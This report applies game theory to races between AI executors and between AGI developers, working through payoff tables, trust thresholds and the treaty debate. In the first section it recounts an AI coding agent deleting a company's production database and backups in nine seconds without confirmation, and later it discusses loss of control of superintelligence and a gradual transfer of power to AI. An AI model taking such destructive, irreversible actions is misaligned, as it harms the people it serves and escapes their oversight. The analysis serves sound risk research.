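# Game-theoretic models of speed races and stable mutual restraint

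## What is a speed race between AI executors, and how does game theory describe one?

In a speed race between AI executors, rivals let AI systems act for them, and the side that acts sooner gains at the other's expense. An AI executor carries out decisions itself, such as placing a trade, changing code or responding to an attack, while an adviser only recommends them to a person. Because an executor can act in seconds, pausing for a person to check its work is slow by comparison, and a firm or army that keeps the pause may lose to one that drops it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work out when rivals will keep the pause anyway.

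Suppose two building contractors compete for the same repair jobs, and each has an AI executor that reads customers' requests and writes quotes. At Firm 1, a manager approves every quote before it goes out, while Firm 2 lets its executor send quotes immediately. If the executors are equally good, Firm 2's quote reaches the customer before Firm 1's, and the gap is the time Firm 1's manager takes to approve the quote.

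How much a head start matters depends on how customers choose, and it may matter a great deal when customers use AI agents too. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which AI assistants shopped for customers and other AI agents answered for restaurants and contractors. Every model they tested favoured the first proposal to arrive. The assistants accepted it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and hardly ever accepted the third. The preference was weakest when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 shopped for a contractor, where the first proposal won 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. The researchers concluded that a business in such a market gains more from answering faster than from improving its offer. However, the simulated businesses did not learn from lost orders and speed up, so the study measured the advantage of speed but did not observe a race.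 The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may favour the first proposal less.

The benefit of the pause is a chance to catch an error before it takes effect, or to stop it partway through. In May 2022 a trader at a Citigroup subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistyped and created an order for $444 billion. According to the British markets regulator, the FCA (2024), the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of this and let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm, which began selling it in portions meant to last the rest of the day. The trader cancelled after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, less than one per cent of what it held. Selling slowly prevented much of the damage. The approval step worked badly, because the trader could override a pop-up alert without reading all of it.

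In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that runs a rental management platform, along with all the backups, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-written summary. Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds* described a single command that went through without anyone confirming it, which left nothing to cancel halfway. Neither account suggests that a rival was after the same thing, so a minute's delay would probably have done PocketOS almost no harm. Many pauses are similarly harmless, but the decision to pause is harder when somebody else is waiting to take the job.

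A pause also doesn't add a fixed amount of safety. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems erodes the abilities people need to check them. After a thousand good quotes, Firm 1's manager may approve a bad one. The position paper draws on earlier work on automation and does not measure how quickly those abilities decline.

### Decision speed and development speed

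Firm 2 wins on decision speed, which is how quickly a deployed system acts. A laboratory that skips safety tests to release its next model a month early is competing on development speed, which is how quickly it builds new AI systems. People often don't distinguish between the two. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics as a race to develop, deploy and apply AI systems rapidly.

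Many of the formal models concern development. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), for example, two firms each choose any pace of development from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Once the leader's capabilities get ahead of safety work, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

Such models can inform the study of decision speed because the incentives are similar. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, pointed out that if every company cuts back on safety to go faster, they all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. Likewise, if two contractors both drop the manager's approval for quotes, neither gains a speed advantage over the other, and both send out more bad quotes.

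The analogy breaks down in at least three places. One is that a lead in development lasts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies choose each round between Safe, which adds 1 to their progress, and Unsafe, which adds 1.5 but risks a setback that wipes out the company's whole payoff. The prize goes to whoever is ahead when the race ends, after nine rounds on average. Over nine rounds, a company that always chose Unsafe would reach 13.5 against 9 for a rival that always chose Safe, so the extra progress from the first round still counts in the last. By contrast, if Firm 2 wins Monday's job with a quick quote, the two firms still start level on Tuesday, unless winning also brings reputation or useful data. When it brings neither, a development model will overstate the value of one fast move.

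Another difference is the time available to respond. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the development race and includes players who act safely in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move. This strategy works only if a player can see the rival's move and respond while it still matters. Training a new model takes long enough to allow some response, but a trade that finishes in a fraction of a second may not. However, executors meet far more often than laboratories release models, so they have many more later rounds.

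Slowing down also reduces risk sooner in a decision race than in a development model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capabilities that are already ahead of safety continue to create risk while both firms pause. In a decision race, if Firm 2 brings back its manager, the extra errors stop with the next quote.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a player is anyone whose choice affects the result. The players here are Firm 1 and Firm 2. Each chooses either Deliberate, which keeps the delay for checking, or Fast, which lets the executor act at once. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. In this example, a firm's payoff is how much more or less money it earns per week than it would if both firms deliberated, so each firm's payoff is 0 when both deliberate.

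The gain from being the only fast side is *w*, here the jobs a firm wins because its quotes arrive first. The loss from being the only slow side is *x*, which may differ from *w* because a customer who keeps getting late quotes from one firm may stop asking it at all. The extra error rate of acting fast is *q*, the chance in a given week that the executor makes a costly mistake that the manager would have caught. Mistakes that the manager would have missed do not count towards *q*, so if checking gets worse, as Mitchell and colleagues expect, *q* falls even if the executor does not improve.

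Each of these mistakes costs *a* to the firm that makes it and *b* to its rival. Suppose Firm 2 misplaces a decimal point and commits to a roof at a tenth of the proper price. Its loss on the roof is *a*. Firm 1 then has to explain to the neighbours why it charges ten times as much, and any business it loses as a result is *b*. The Citigroup error had both kinds of cost. Fortune (2024) put the bank's direct cost at $48 million and reported that the selling briefly sent major European indices down more than 4 per cent, a loss for people who had made no mistake. The FCA said only that the sales coincided with a short-lived fall.

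The table gives Firm 1's payoff in each case; Firm 2's is the mirror image. The figures are invented and are in thousands of dollars a week, with *w* = 8, *x* = 10, *a* = 200, *b* = 100 and *q* = 2 per cent.

| Firm 1's choice | Firm 2 deliberates | Firm 2 acts fast |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 0 | −*x* − *qb* = −12 |
| Fast | *w* − *qa* = 4 | −*q*(*a* + *b*) = −6 |

When both firms are fast, neither is first, so *w* and *x* drop out of the payoffs. Each firm bears the losses from its own mistakes and its share of the losses from the other's.

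A best reply is the choice that gives a player the most, given what the other player does. Fast is Firm 1's best reply in both cases, since it gives Firm 1 4 rather than 0 if Firm 2 deliberates, and −6 rather than −12 if Firm 2 is fast. Fast is the best reply to a slow rival when *w* is greater than *qa*, and to a fast rival when *x* is greater than *qa*. The harm to the rival, *b*, appears in neither condition, because Firm 1 loses *qb* whenever Firm 2 is fast, whatever Firm 1 does, and the harm Firm 1 does to Firm 2 is not part of Firm 1's payoff. This is a large part of why both can end up worse off.

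A dominant strategy is a choice that is the best reply to everything the rival might do. With these figures, Fast is dominant for both firms. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The only equilibrium here is for both firms to act fast, which leaves each with −6, though each would have had 0 if both had stayed slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Discussion alone does not help. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI and lose demand as a result, which is a game with the same structure. It notes that even if every firm admits that restraint would raise profits, each firm's best choice stays the same.

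The result depends on *q*. When *q* is 6 per cent, a firm that acts fast loses 12 a week to its own mistakes, which is more than either *w* or *x*, so Deliberate is dominant and the firms stay slow without any agreement. When *q* is between 4 and 5 per cent, each firm's best reply is to do whatever the other does, so there are two equilibria, one slow and one fast (an assurance game). Mutual restraint, the outcome in which both sides stay slow, is stable whenever neither gains by speeding up, which in this example requires *qa* to be at least as large as *w*.

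### What two firms and four payoffs leave out

Real races often have more than two players, and the number of players can change the outcome. In the simplest version of the model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm keeps the whole saving *s* from each task it automates, but the resulting loss of demand, ℓ, spreads over all *N* firms, so the firm bears only ℓ/*N* of it. Automating pays as soon as *N* is greater than ℓ/*s*. If the loss is five times the saving, a group of four firms will all hold back, but a group of six will all automate everything. The model concerns the deployment of AI and doesn't include a race for speed, but our contractors would face a similar problem, because a third firm that acts fast could take jobs from two that had agreed to wait.

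The example also assumes that each firm can see what speed the other has chosen. In practice, Firm 1 cannot tell whether Firm 2's manager reads the quotes or just clicks "approve". Askell and colleagues raise the same difficulty for AI development, where it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lag before rivals can see a firm's new capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain.

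The table also leaves out time, since it covers one week and the contractors will meet again the next. Askell and colleagues expect repeated games to be easier to solve than single ones, because players can build trust early and have reason to fear retaliation. They warn that one-shot examples lean towards pessimism. They also note that cooperation comes in degrees, so a firm could hold only quotes above $10,000 for review, or wait thirty seconds before sending a quote.

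The table also leaves out a less obvious possibility, that speed may be good for both firms. Two fast firms in the table do no better than two slow ones, which assumes that speed only moves business from one to the other. In the development race modelled by Han and colleagues, players compete for a large prize in the near future, and unsafe players move *s* times as fast as safe ones. Everyone does better by being unsafe if the risk of a setback is below 1 − 1/*s*, which is one third when *s* is 1.5. Contractors might be in a similar position if quick quotes brought in customers who would otherwise not have bothered, or if both firms saved a manager's salary. In that case, going fast together would not be a failure, at least for the firms.

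Even the sign of *x* is an assumption. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) documented that some online retailers change their prices more often than their competitors. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) modeled this kind of speed difference and showed that one firm with a faster algorithm can push up prices on its own, even if its rival cannot collude. A slow seller in such a market might lose little, or even gain, from the higher prices that customers pay. The table leaves out those customers, as well as the people who lost their reservations when PocketOS lost its database.

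To predict whether two rivals will stay slow, one needs to know three things. The first is what each side gains by being the only fast one and loses by being the only slow one, compared with what it loses through its own errors. The second is how much higher the error rate must be when executors act at once before slowing down is worthwhile, either for one side alone or because the danger falls on both. The third is how soon and how reliably each side must be able to detect that the other has sped up for a promise to stay slow to be worth keeping.

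## When is a speed race a prisoner's dilemma, and when is it an assurance game?

Whether two firms can both stay slow depends mainly on *qa*, the loss a firm suffers from its own mistakes when it acts fast. If its rival is slow, a firm does better by acting fast when *w*, the gain from being the only fast firm, is more than *qa*. If its rival is fast, it does better by acting fast when *x*, the loss from being the only slow firm, is more than *qa*. Together, the two comparisons give four possible games.

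| | *qa* is less than *x* | *qa* is more than *x* |
|---|---|---|
| *qa* is less than *w* | Prisoner's dilemma: Fast is best whatever the rival does | Chicken: the best reply is the opposite of the rival's choice |
| *qa* is more than *w* | Assurance game: the best reply is to copy the rival | Deliberate is best whatever the rival does |

An assurance game is possible only if *x* is larger than *w*, and chicken only if *w* is larger than *x*. Either could be true of contractors. If customers stop asking a firm for quotes because it always answers late, the only slow firm loses a lot, so *x* is large. If regular customers are willing to wait, but quick quotes bring in people who would otherwise have put off the repair, the only fast firm gains a lot and the slow one loses little, so *w* is larger than *x*.

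### Four games between the same two firms

Suppose *w* = 4, *x* = 6, *a* = 100 and *b* = 50, in thousands of dollars a week. The tables again give Firm 1's payoffs. When *q* is 2 per cent, *qa* is 2, which is below both *w* and *x*.

| *q* = 2% | Firm 2 deliberates | Firm 2 acts fast |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 0 | −7 |
| Fast | 2 | −3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Fast is better in both columns, so both firms act fast and each loses 3 a week.

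When *q* is 5 per cent, *qa* is 5, which lies between *w* and *x*.

| *q* = 5% | Firm 2 deliberates | Firm 2 acts fast |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 0 | −8.5 |
| Fast | −1 | −7.5 |

Now a firm that speeds up alone gains 4 from the jobs it wins but loses 5 from its mistakes, so it prefers to stay slow if its rival is slow. If its rival is fast, it prefers to be fast too, because it loses 7.5 by being fast and 8.5 by staying slow. Both firms being slow is an equilibrium, and so is both being fast.

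When *q* is 8 per cent, *qa* is 8 and exceeds both *w* and *x*.

| *q* = 8% | Firm 2 deliberates | Firm 2 acts fast |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 0 | −10 |
| Fast | −4 | −12 |

Deliberate is now the dominant strategy, so Firm 1 keeps its manager even if Firm 2 does not. A later section discusses the further questions that slowing down alone raises in models of AI development.

To get chicken, swap the two speed payoffs so that *w* = 6 and *x* = 4, and keep *q* at 5 per cent.

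| *q* = 5%, *w* and *x* swapped | Firm 2 deliberates | Firm 2 acts fast |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 0 | −6.5 |
| Fast | 1 | −7.5 |

Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. It has two equilibria, and in each, one firm speeds up and the other waits. If Firm 1 speeds up, it gains 1 a week while Firm 2 loses 6.5. Firm 2 still won't speed up, because it would then lose 7.5. The payoffs do not determine which firm will be the one to speed up. In an assurance game, confidence that the rival will wait is a reason to wait too, but in Chicken it is a reason to speed up. With these numbers, Firm 1 should speed up if it thinks Firm 2 is more than 50 per cent likely to wait.

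### Harm to the rival

The harm to the rival, *b*, is in neither comparison, so it doesn't affect which of the four games the firms are playing. Suppose *b* triples from 50 to 150 in the assurance game at 5 per cent. Firm 1 then loses an extra 5 a week whenever Firm 2 is fast, so its payoffs in that column fall to −13.5 if it is slow and −12.5 if it is fast, and fast is still better by 1. In the dilemma at 2 per cent, tripling *b* raises each firm's loss when both are fast from 3 to 5, but gives neither firm any more reason to slow down.

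A prisoner's dilemma can become an assurance game if firms have to pay for the harm they do. Suppose *q* is 3 per cent. A firm's own mistakes cost it 3 a week, which is less than *w*, so the game is a dilemma. If a court made each firm compensate the other in full, each error would cost the firm that made it 150 instead of 100. The weekly cost would rise to 4.5, which is between *w* and *x*, so the game would become an assurance game.

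Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a problem of this kind among firms that deploy AI agents, a case closer to the contractors than the race to build AI is. They expect the cost of having agents do a task to keep falling, while human time limits how far the cost of having people check the result can fall. Deploying agents without checks then becomes "privately rational", because a firm keeps the gains and spreads the risk over everyone else. They want liability rules that put the risk back on the firm. In the contractors' terms, the pause gets more expensive, *a* is small and most of the harm falls on others. However, this is a prisoner's dilemma for the firms only if they are among those who suffer. If the bad quotes hurt only homeowners, two fast firms may both do well, and the loss won't appear in their payoff table.

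A similar effect appears in a model of development speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect whether a player delays or deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. A larger catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which players race at an expected loss. Private liability does raise the cost of unsafe deployment in this model, as it does for the contractors.

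### More accurate executors

A better executor can make restraint harder. Suppose the two contractors are both deliberating when *q* is 5 per cent, and an update to the executor cuts *q* to 2 per cent. Going fast against a slow rival used to be a losing move, but now it gains 2 a week. Both firms drop the manager's approval, and each firm's payoff falls from 0 to −3. Neither has broken a promise or lost trust in the other, but each would now speed up even if it were certain that the other would wait.

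The loss is greatest just after the game changes. When *q* is 4.1 per cent, both firms can still stay slow and lose nothing. At 3.9 per cent they both go fast, and each loses 5.85 a week. From then on the loss falls in proportion to *q*, reaching zero when the executor makes no mistakes that a manager would have caught. Improvement also helps firms that were already racing. Two fast firms at 5 per cent lose 7.5 each, and the same update cuts that to 3. Improvement hurts only firms that had managed to hold back, and the table omits one benefit even to them, which is that a firm that keeps its manager has fewer bad quotes to correct when the executor is more accurate.

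The game can shift to a dilemma even if the executor doesn't improve, because *q* also falls when a manager gets worse at checking. A rise in *w* can cause the same shift. Being first will be worth more if more customers hand their shopping to AI assistants like those Bansal and colleagues tested, and once *w* passes 5 in our example, an error rate of 5 per cent is too low to keep the firms slow.

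### How much trust an assurance game requires

In an assurance game, Firm 1 has to decide how far it believes that Firm 2 will wait. Let *p* be the probability that it gives to this. If Firm 1 acts fast, it gains *w* with probability *p* and avoids losing *x* with probability 1 − *p*, so speed is worth *pw* + (1 − *p*)*x* on average. It costs *qa* either way. Deliberate is the better choice when *qa* is at least as large as this average, and solving for *p* gives the least belief in the rival's restraint that justifies waiting:

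*p*\* = (*x* − *qa*) / (*x* − *w*)

With *w* = 4 and *x* = 6, *p*\* is 75 per cent when *q* is 4.5 per cent, 50 per cent when *q* is 5 per cent, and 25 per cent when *q* is 5.5 per cent. So two assurance games can have the same equilibria but require very different amounts of trust.

When *q* is 4.5 per cent, a firm that speeds up against a slow rival is 0.5 worse off than if it had waited, while a firm that waits against a fast rival is 1.5 worse off than if it had sped up. The second loss is three times the first, so Firm 1 needs odds of three to one that Firm 2 will wait to justify waiting itself.

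This is the idea behind risk dominance. In a game like this one, with two firms in the same position, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its choice is better for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to make either choice. When *q* is 4.5 per cent, Firm 1 would expect to lose about 4.1 by deliberating at those even odds and about 3.6 by acting fast. Fast is therefore risk dominant, although both firms would much rather both deliberate, at 0 each, than both act fast, at −6.75 each. Deliberate becomes risk dominant when *p*\* falls below 50 per cent, which happens when *qa* is more than halfway from *w* to *x*. In our example, *q* must exceed 5 per cent.

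Risk dominance matters most when the players know little about each other. Even if Firm 1 thinks that Firm 2 means well, it must also consider whether Firm 2 trusts it. Suppose each firm will hold back only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the other will, and Firm 1 has heard that Firm 2 is only 60 per cent sure that Firm 1 will hold back. Firm 2 will then act fast, so Firm 1 should too.

Talking can help here, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. If Firm 2 promises to wait and expects Firm 1 to wait, it has no reason to break the promise. A commitment with a large enough penalty for breaking it would go further and change the payoffs. Inspection changes *p* but not the payoffs.

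### The dispute over AI races

Writers disagree about which of these games describes the race to develop advanced AI. Their models all concern development speed, but the logic is the same as for the contractors. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) begins by modelling the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Growth is highest if they cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) say that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

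The distinction matters for a treaty because a state in a prisoner's dilemma would break an agreement even if it fully expected the other side to keep it. In an assurance game, a state with that expectation would have no reason to break the agreement, so the difficulty would be convincing each side that the other was complying.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) get both games from a single model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND report. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI first, which is worth *A* to that country and *B* to the other. Countries at the same pace have equal chances of being first, but one that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *r*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

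A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − *r*, which is worth (0.5 − *r*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is an assurance game, in which both countries accelerating and both staying at the baseline are equilibria. If being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40 and *r* is 30 per cent, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the countries can hold back together only if they put the cost of the added danger above 12. This is compatible with Root's finding that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control to his model could create conditions for cooperation, so the disagreement is mostly about a few premises.

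One factor is how much winning is worth. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but they question whether a state could ever gain it, because rivals will keep pace if they can steal the research and may attack the project before it succeeds if they can't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a state might need to be many steps ahead, not just one, to have a decisive advantage. If these arguments are right, *A* is closer to *B* than advocates of racing suppose, and the case for a prisoner's dilemma is weaker.

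In the contractors' game, the harm from losing, *x*, has no effect on whether restraint is stable once both sides have achieved it, although advocates of racing often appeal to how terrible losing would be. If *x* rises from 6 to 20 while *q* stays at 5 per cent, speeding up against a slow rival still loses money, so the game is still an assurance game, but *p*\* rises from 50 to 94 per cent. A great fear of losing therefore doesn't make the race a dilemma, but each side will need to be nearly certain that the other will hold back before it does so itself. Fear of losing leaves the stability of restraint unchanged only if nobody wins under mutual restraint. In the model that Abraham and colleagues use, somebody always wins, so a country that holds back against a cautious rival still has an even chance of coming second, and the fear of losing gives it a reason to accelerate.

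Researchers also disagree about how much danger a racer brings on itself. Katzke and Futerman think the case for racing undermines itself, because an AI system that could overwhelm the armies of great powers would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Such a system would probably also have to improve so quickly that they had little time to develop ways of controlling it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list other dangers, including misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, and point out that making an AI system do what its developers intend would remove only some of them. None of these authors estimates how likely such outcomes are.

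In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with how good it is to win safely, before a state prefers to pause. They assume that a state that wins a race to superintelligence has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers that they acknowledge are very uncertain. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot, their formulas give a race if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in an assurance game. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, these boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns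 for a ban on developing superintelligence.

These boundaries depend on whether a state makes the world any safer by holding back when its rival is racing, a premise that gets less attention. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because the cautious state may still win and would then win safely. This is why pausing can be dominant there. In Abraham and colleagues' model, one accelerating country creates the full danger and a second adds none, so a country facing an accelerating rival always does better to accelerate too, however large *c* is. They acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. It could become chicken, which they regard as unrealistic for AGI. In the example above, the game would become chicken if the first country to accelerate added a danger that lowered payoffs by less than 12 and the second added one that lowered them by more than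 12.

The same premise helps to explain why a shared catastrophe cancels out in some models and deters racing in others. If the rival is going to race anyway, the danger exists whatever a state does, so it does not affect the decision. If the rival is holding back, the state would create the danger by racing. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the lowest probability of the rival holding back that justifies doing the same is the gain from accelerating alone divided by *c*. With a gain of 12, it is 50 per cent when *c* is 24 and 10 per cent when *c* is 120.

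Katzke and Futerman conclude from similar reasoning that verification of a treaty could be "far from perfect", because the trust required falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. That is true in the RAND model but not in general. For the contractors, a larger *b* widens the gap without changing *p*\*. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case that requires a great deal of trust. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and it regards a Chinese lead as equally disastrous. The United States therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too.

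Their payoff table implies something very different. The table below compares it with the first and last of the four tables in which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the racers' view step by step. The final column is this report's own calculation, which applies the contractors' reasoning to the published payoffs.

| Payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Least belief that justifies holding back |
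|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | No belief is enough |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, final version | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |

Katzke and Futerman's figures fit their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell of their table, so that order is used here.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs in three steps. They first cut the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone pays 4 and mutual restraint pays 3. They then cut the payoff from racing alone to 3, equal to the payoff from mutual restraint, because winning may bring less than advocates of racing expect. The game becomes an assurance game only when they raise the payoff from mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation and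 perhaps deterrence would reduce the dangers further. This last step assumes that two states that are not racing will also cooperate, but they might both just be going slowly.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs is meaningful. The order is enough to identify the game, but not to determine how much trust it requires. If mutual restraint were worth 3.1 instead of 5, the order would be the same, but the minimum probability each side must assign to the other's restraint for its own restraint to be worthwhile would rise from 33 to 91 per cent. Even if the AI race is an assurance game, a treaty may therefore be hard to keep.

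Both sides must also see the payoffs in the same way. Abraham and colleagues assume that they do, and say the game would change if they did not. One optimistic firm can be enough to start a race. Suppose Firm 1 believes that *q* is 5 per cent and Firm 2 believes it is 2 per cent. Firm 2 will act fast whatever Firm 1 does, so Firm 1 will act fast too, although it would have waited if Firm 2 had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think talk of a race may itself start one. In 2025 they argued that states were not yet racing to AGI, and that a state which started would persuade its rivals that they had to race too.

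Most of the matrices in this dispute use assumed payoffs rather than measured ones. The RAND report by Abraham and colleagues leaves its payoffs as symbols, and the 15 per cent risk in the model of Roussel and colleagues measures what researchers believe. The value of winning a race to superintelligence seems very hard to measure in advance. The equivalent payoffs for AI executors are easier to measure. A contractor could let its executor answer half of all requests immediately, hold the other half for the manager, and compare the jobs won and mistakes made in each half. The trial would still reveal only one of *w* and *x*, because the rival would be either slow or fast while it ran.

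## When does it pay to slow down alone?

Suppose Firm 2 already lets its executor send quotes at once and will not change that policy. With the figures used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma (*w* = 4, *x* = 6, *a* = 100, *b* = 50 and *q* = 2 per cent), Firm 1 loses 3 a week if it is fast too and 7 if it brings back its manager. Slowing down alone costs it 4 a week, so it needs a reason worth at least that much. The reason might be its own mistakes, a lead over its rival, a rival that will slow down too, or customers who pay for care.

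### What could make a contractor wait

If *qa* is larger than both *w* and *x*, the cost of Firm 1's own mistakes is reason enough for it to slow down. At a mistake rate of 2 per cent it is not, but Firm 1 can still gain by checking only some of its quotes. Suppose quotes for whole roofs bring in a tenth of the jobs that depend on speed but account for four fifths of the cost of mistakes. If Firm 1 has the manager check only those quotes, it loses 0.6 a week in jobs and saves 1.6, a net gain of 1 even though Firm 2 checks nothing.

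A lead helps if it is longer than the check. If Firm 1's executor writes a quote in one minute and Firm 2's takes ten, Firm 1's manager can spend almost nine minutes checking the quote and it will still arrive first. The speed loss *x* is then zero, and the check pays if the mistakes it prevents would cost more than the manager's time. But two firms that buy similar executors may finish only seconds apart. A lead of a few seconds leaves time for a second program to reject a roof priced at a tenth of the usual rate, but not for a person to read the quote.

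Firm 1 might also slow down in the hope that Firm 2 will see it and follow. Let *f* be the probability that it does. Firm 1 then expects to lose (1 − *f*)(*x* + *qb*) by slowing down, against *q*(*a* + *b*) if both stay fast, so slowing down pays when

*f* ≥ (*x* − *qa*) / (*x* + *qb*)

This is 57 per cent when *q* is 2 per cent and 12 per cent when *q* is 5 per cent. The harm from the rival's mistakes, *b*, now matters because Firm 1's choice can stop them. Firm 2 also needs a reason to follow. It has one when *q* is 5 per cent, where the game is an assurance game, but when *q* is 2 per cent Firm 1 would need some leverage over it beyond this week's payoffs.

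The number of AI laboratories also affects whether the others follow when one slows down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Faster laboratories have better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out what all of them stand to gain. If one of *N* equal laboratories slows down a little, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a laboratory keeps without it. This condition always holds with two laboratories. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times as much, and with four, more than 8 times.

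The condition gets stricter because one laboratory's restraint improves the others' chances of winning. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But while their chances are below one half, an extra month's lead also shifts those chances more than before, which is a reason to speed up.

Gan also gives an example in which three laboratories each put half their computing power into this research and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one cuts its share to almost nothing, the others cut theirs only to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. If all three cut their shares to almost nothing, it would fall to 6 per cent. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again.

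Finally, slowing down alone can pay if customers reward care. If a visible check brings in extra business worth *r* a week, Firm 1 should slow down against a fast rival when *qa* + *r* is more than *x*, so in this example *r* must be more than 4. Customers must be able to tell which firm checks its quotes, and it must matter to them. The AI shopping assistants in the simulated market described earlier mostly took the first proposal they received, so a contractor there would struggle to earn anything by being careful.

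### Spending a lead on safety

In AI development, a lead can allow a team to take more precautions in much the same way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a model that several later ones build on, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

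The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.3, the leader is 30 per cent safe if *e* is 1 and 60 per cent safe if *e* is 0.5.

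A team therefore needs a smaller lead to justify slowing down if losing is less bad for it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an agreement that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and firms consider money spent on those causes only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster, the lead needed for complete safety falls from 1 to about 0.56. The agreement takes effect only if every firm signs it, so no firm gives up its profits alone.

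When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level *s*. A small cut ε in a team's safety raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). When each team knows only its own capability *c*, the equilibrium is *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. In both cases safety cannot exceed 1.

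These formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | *µ* | *e* | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

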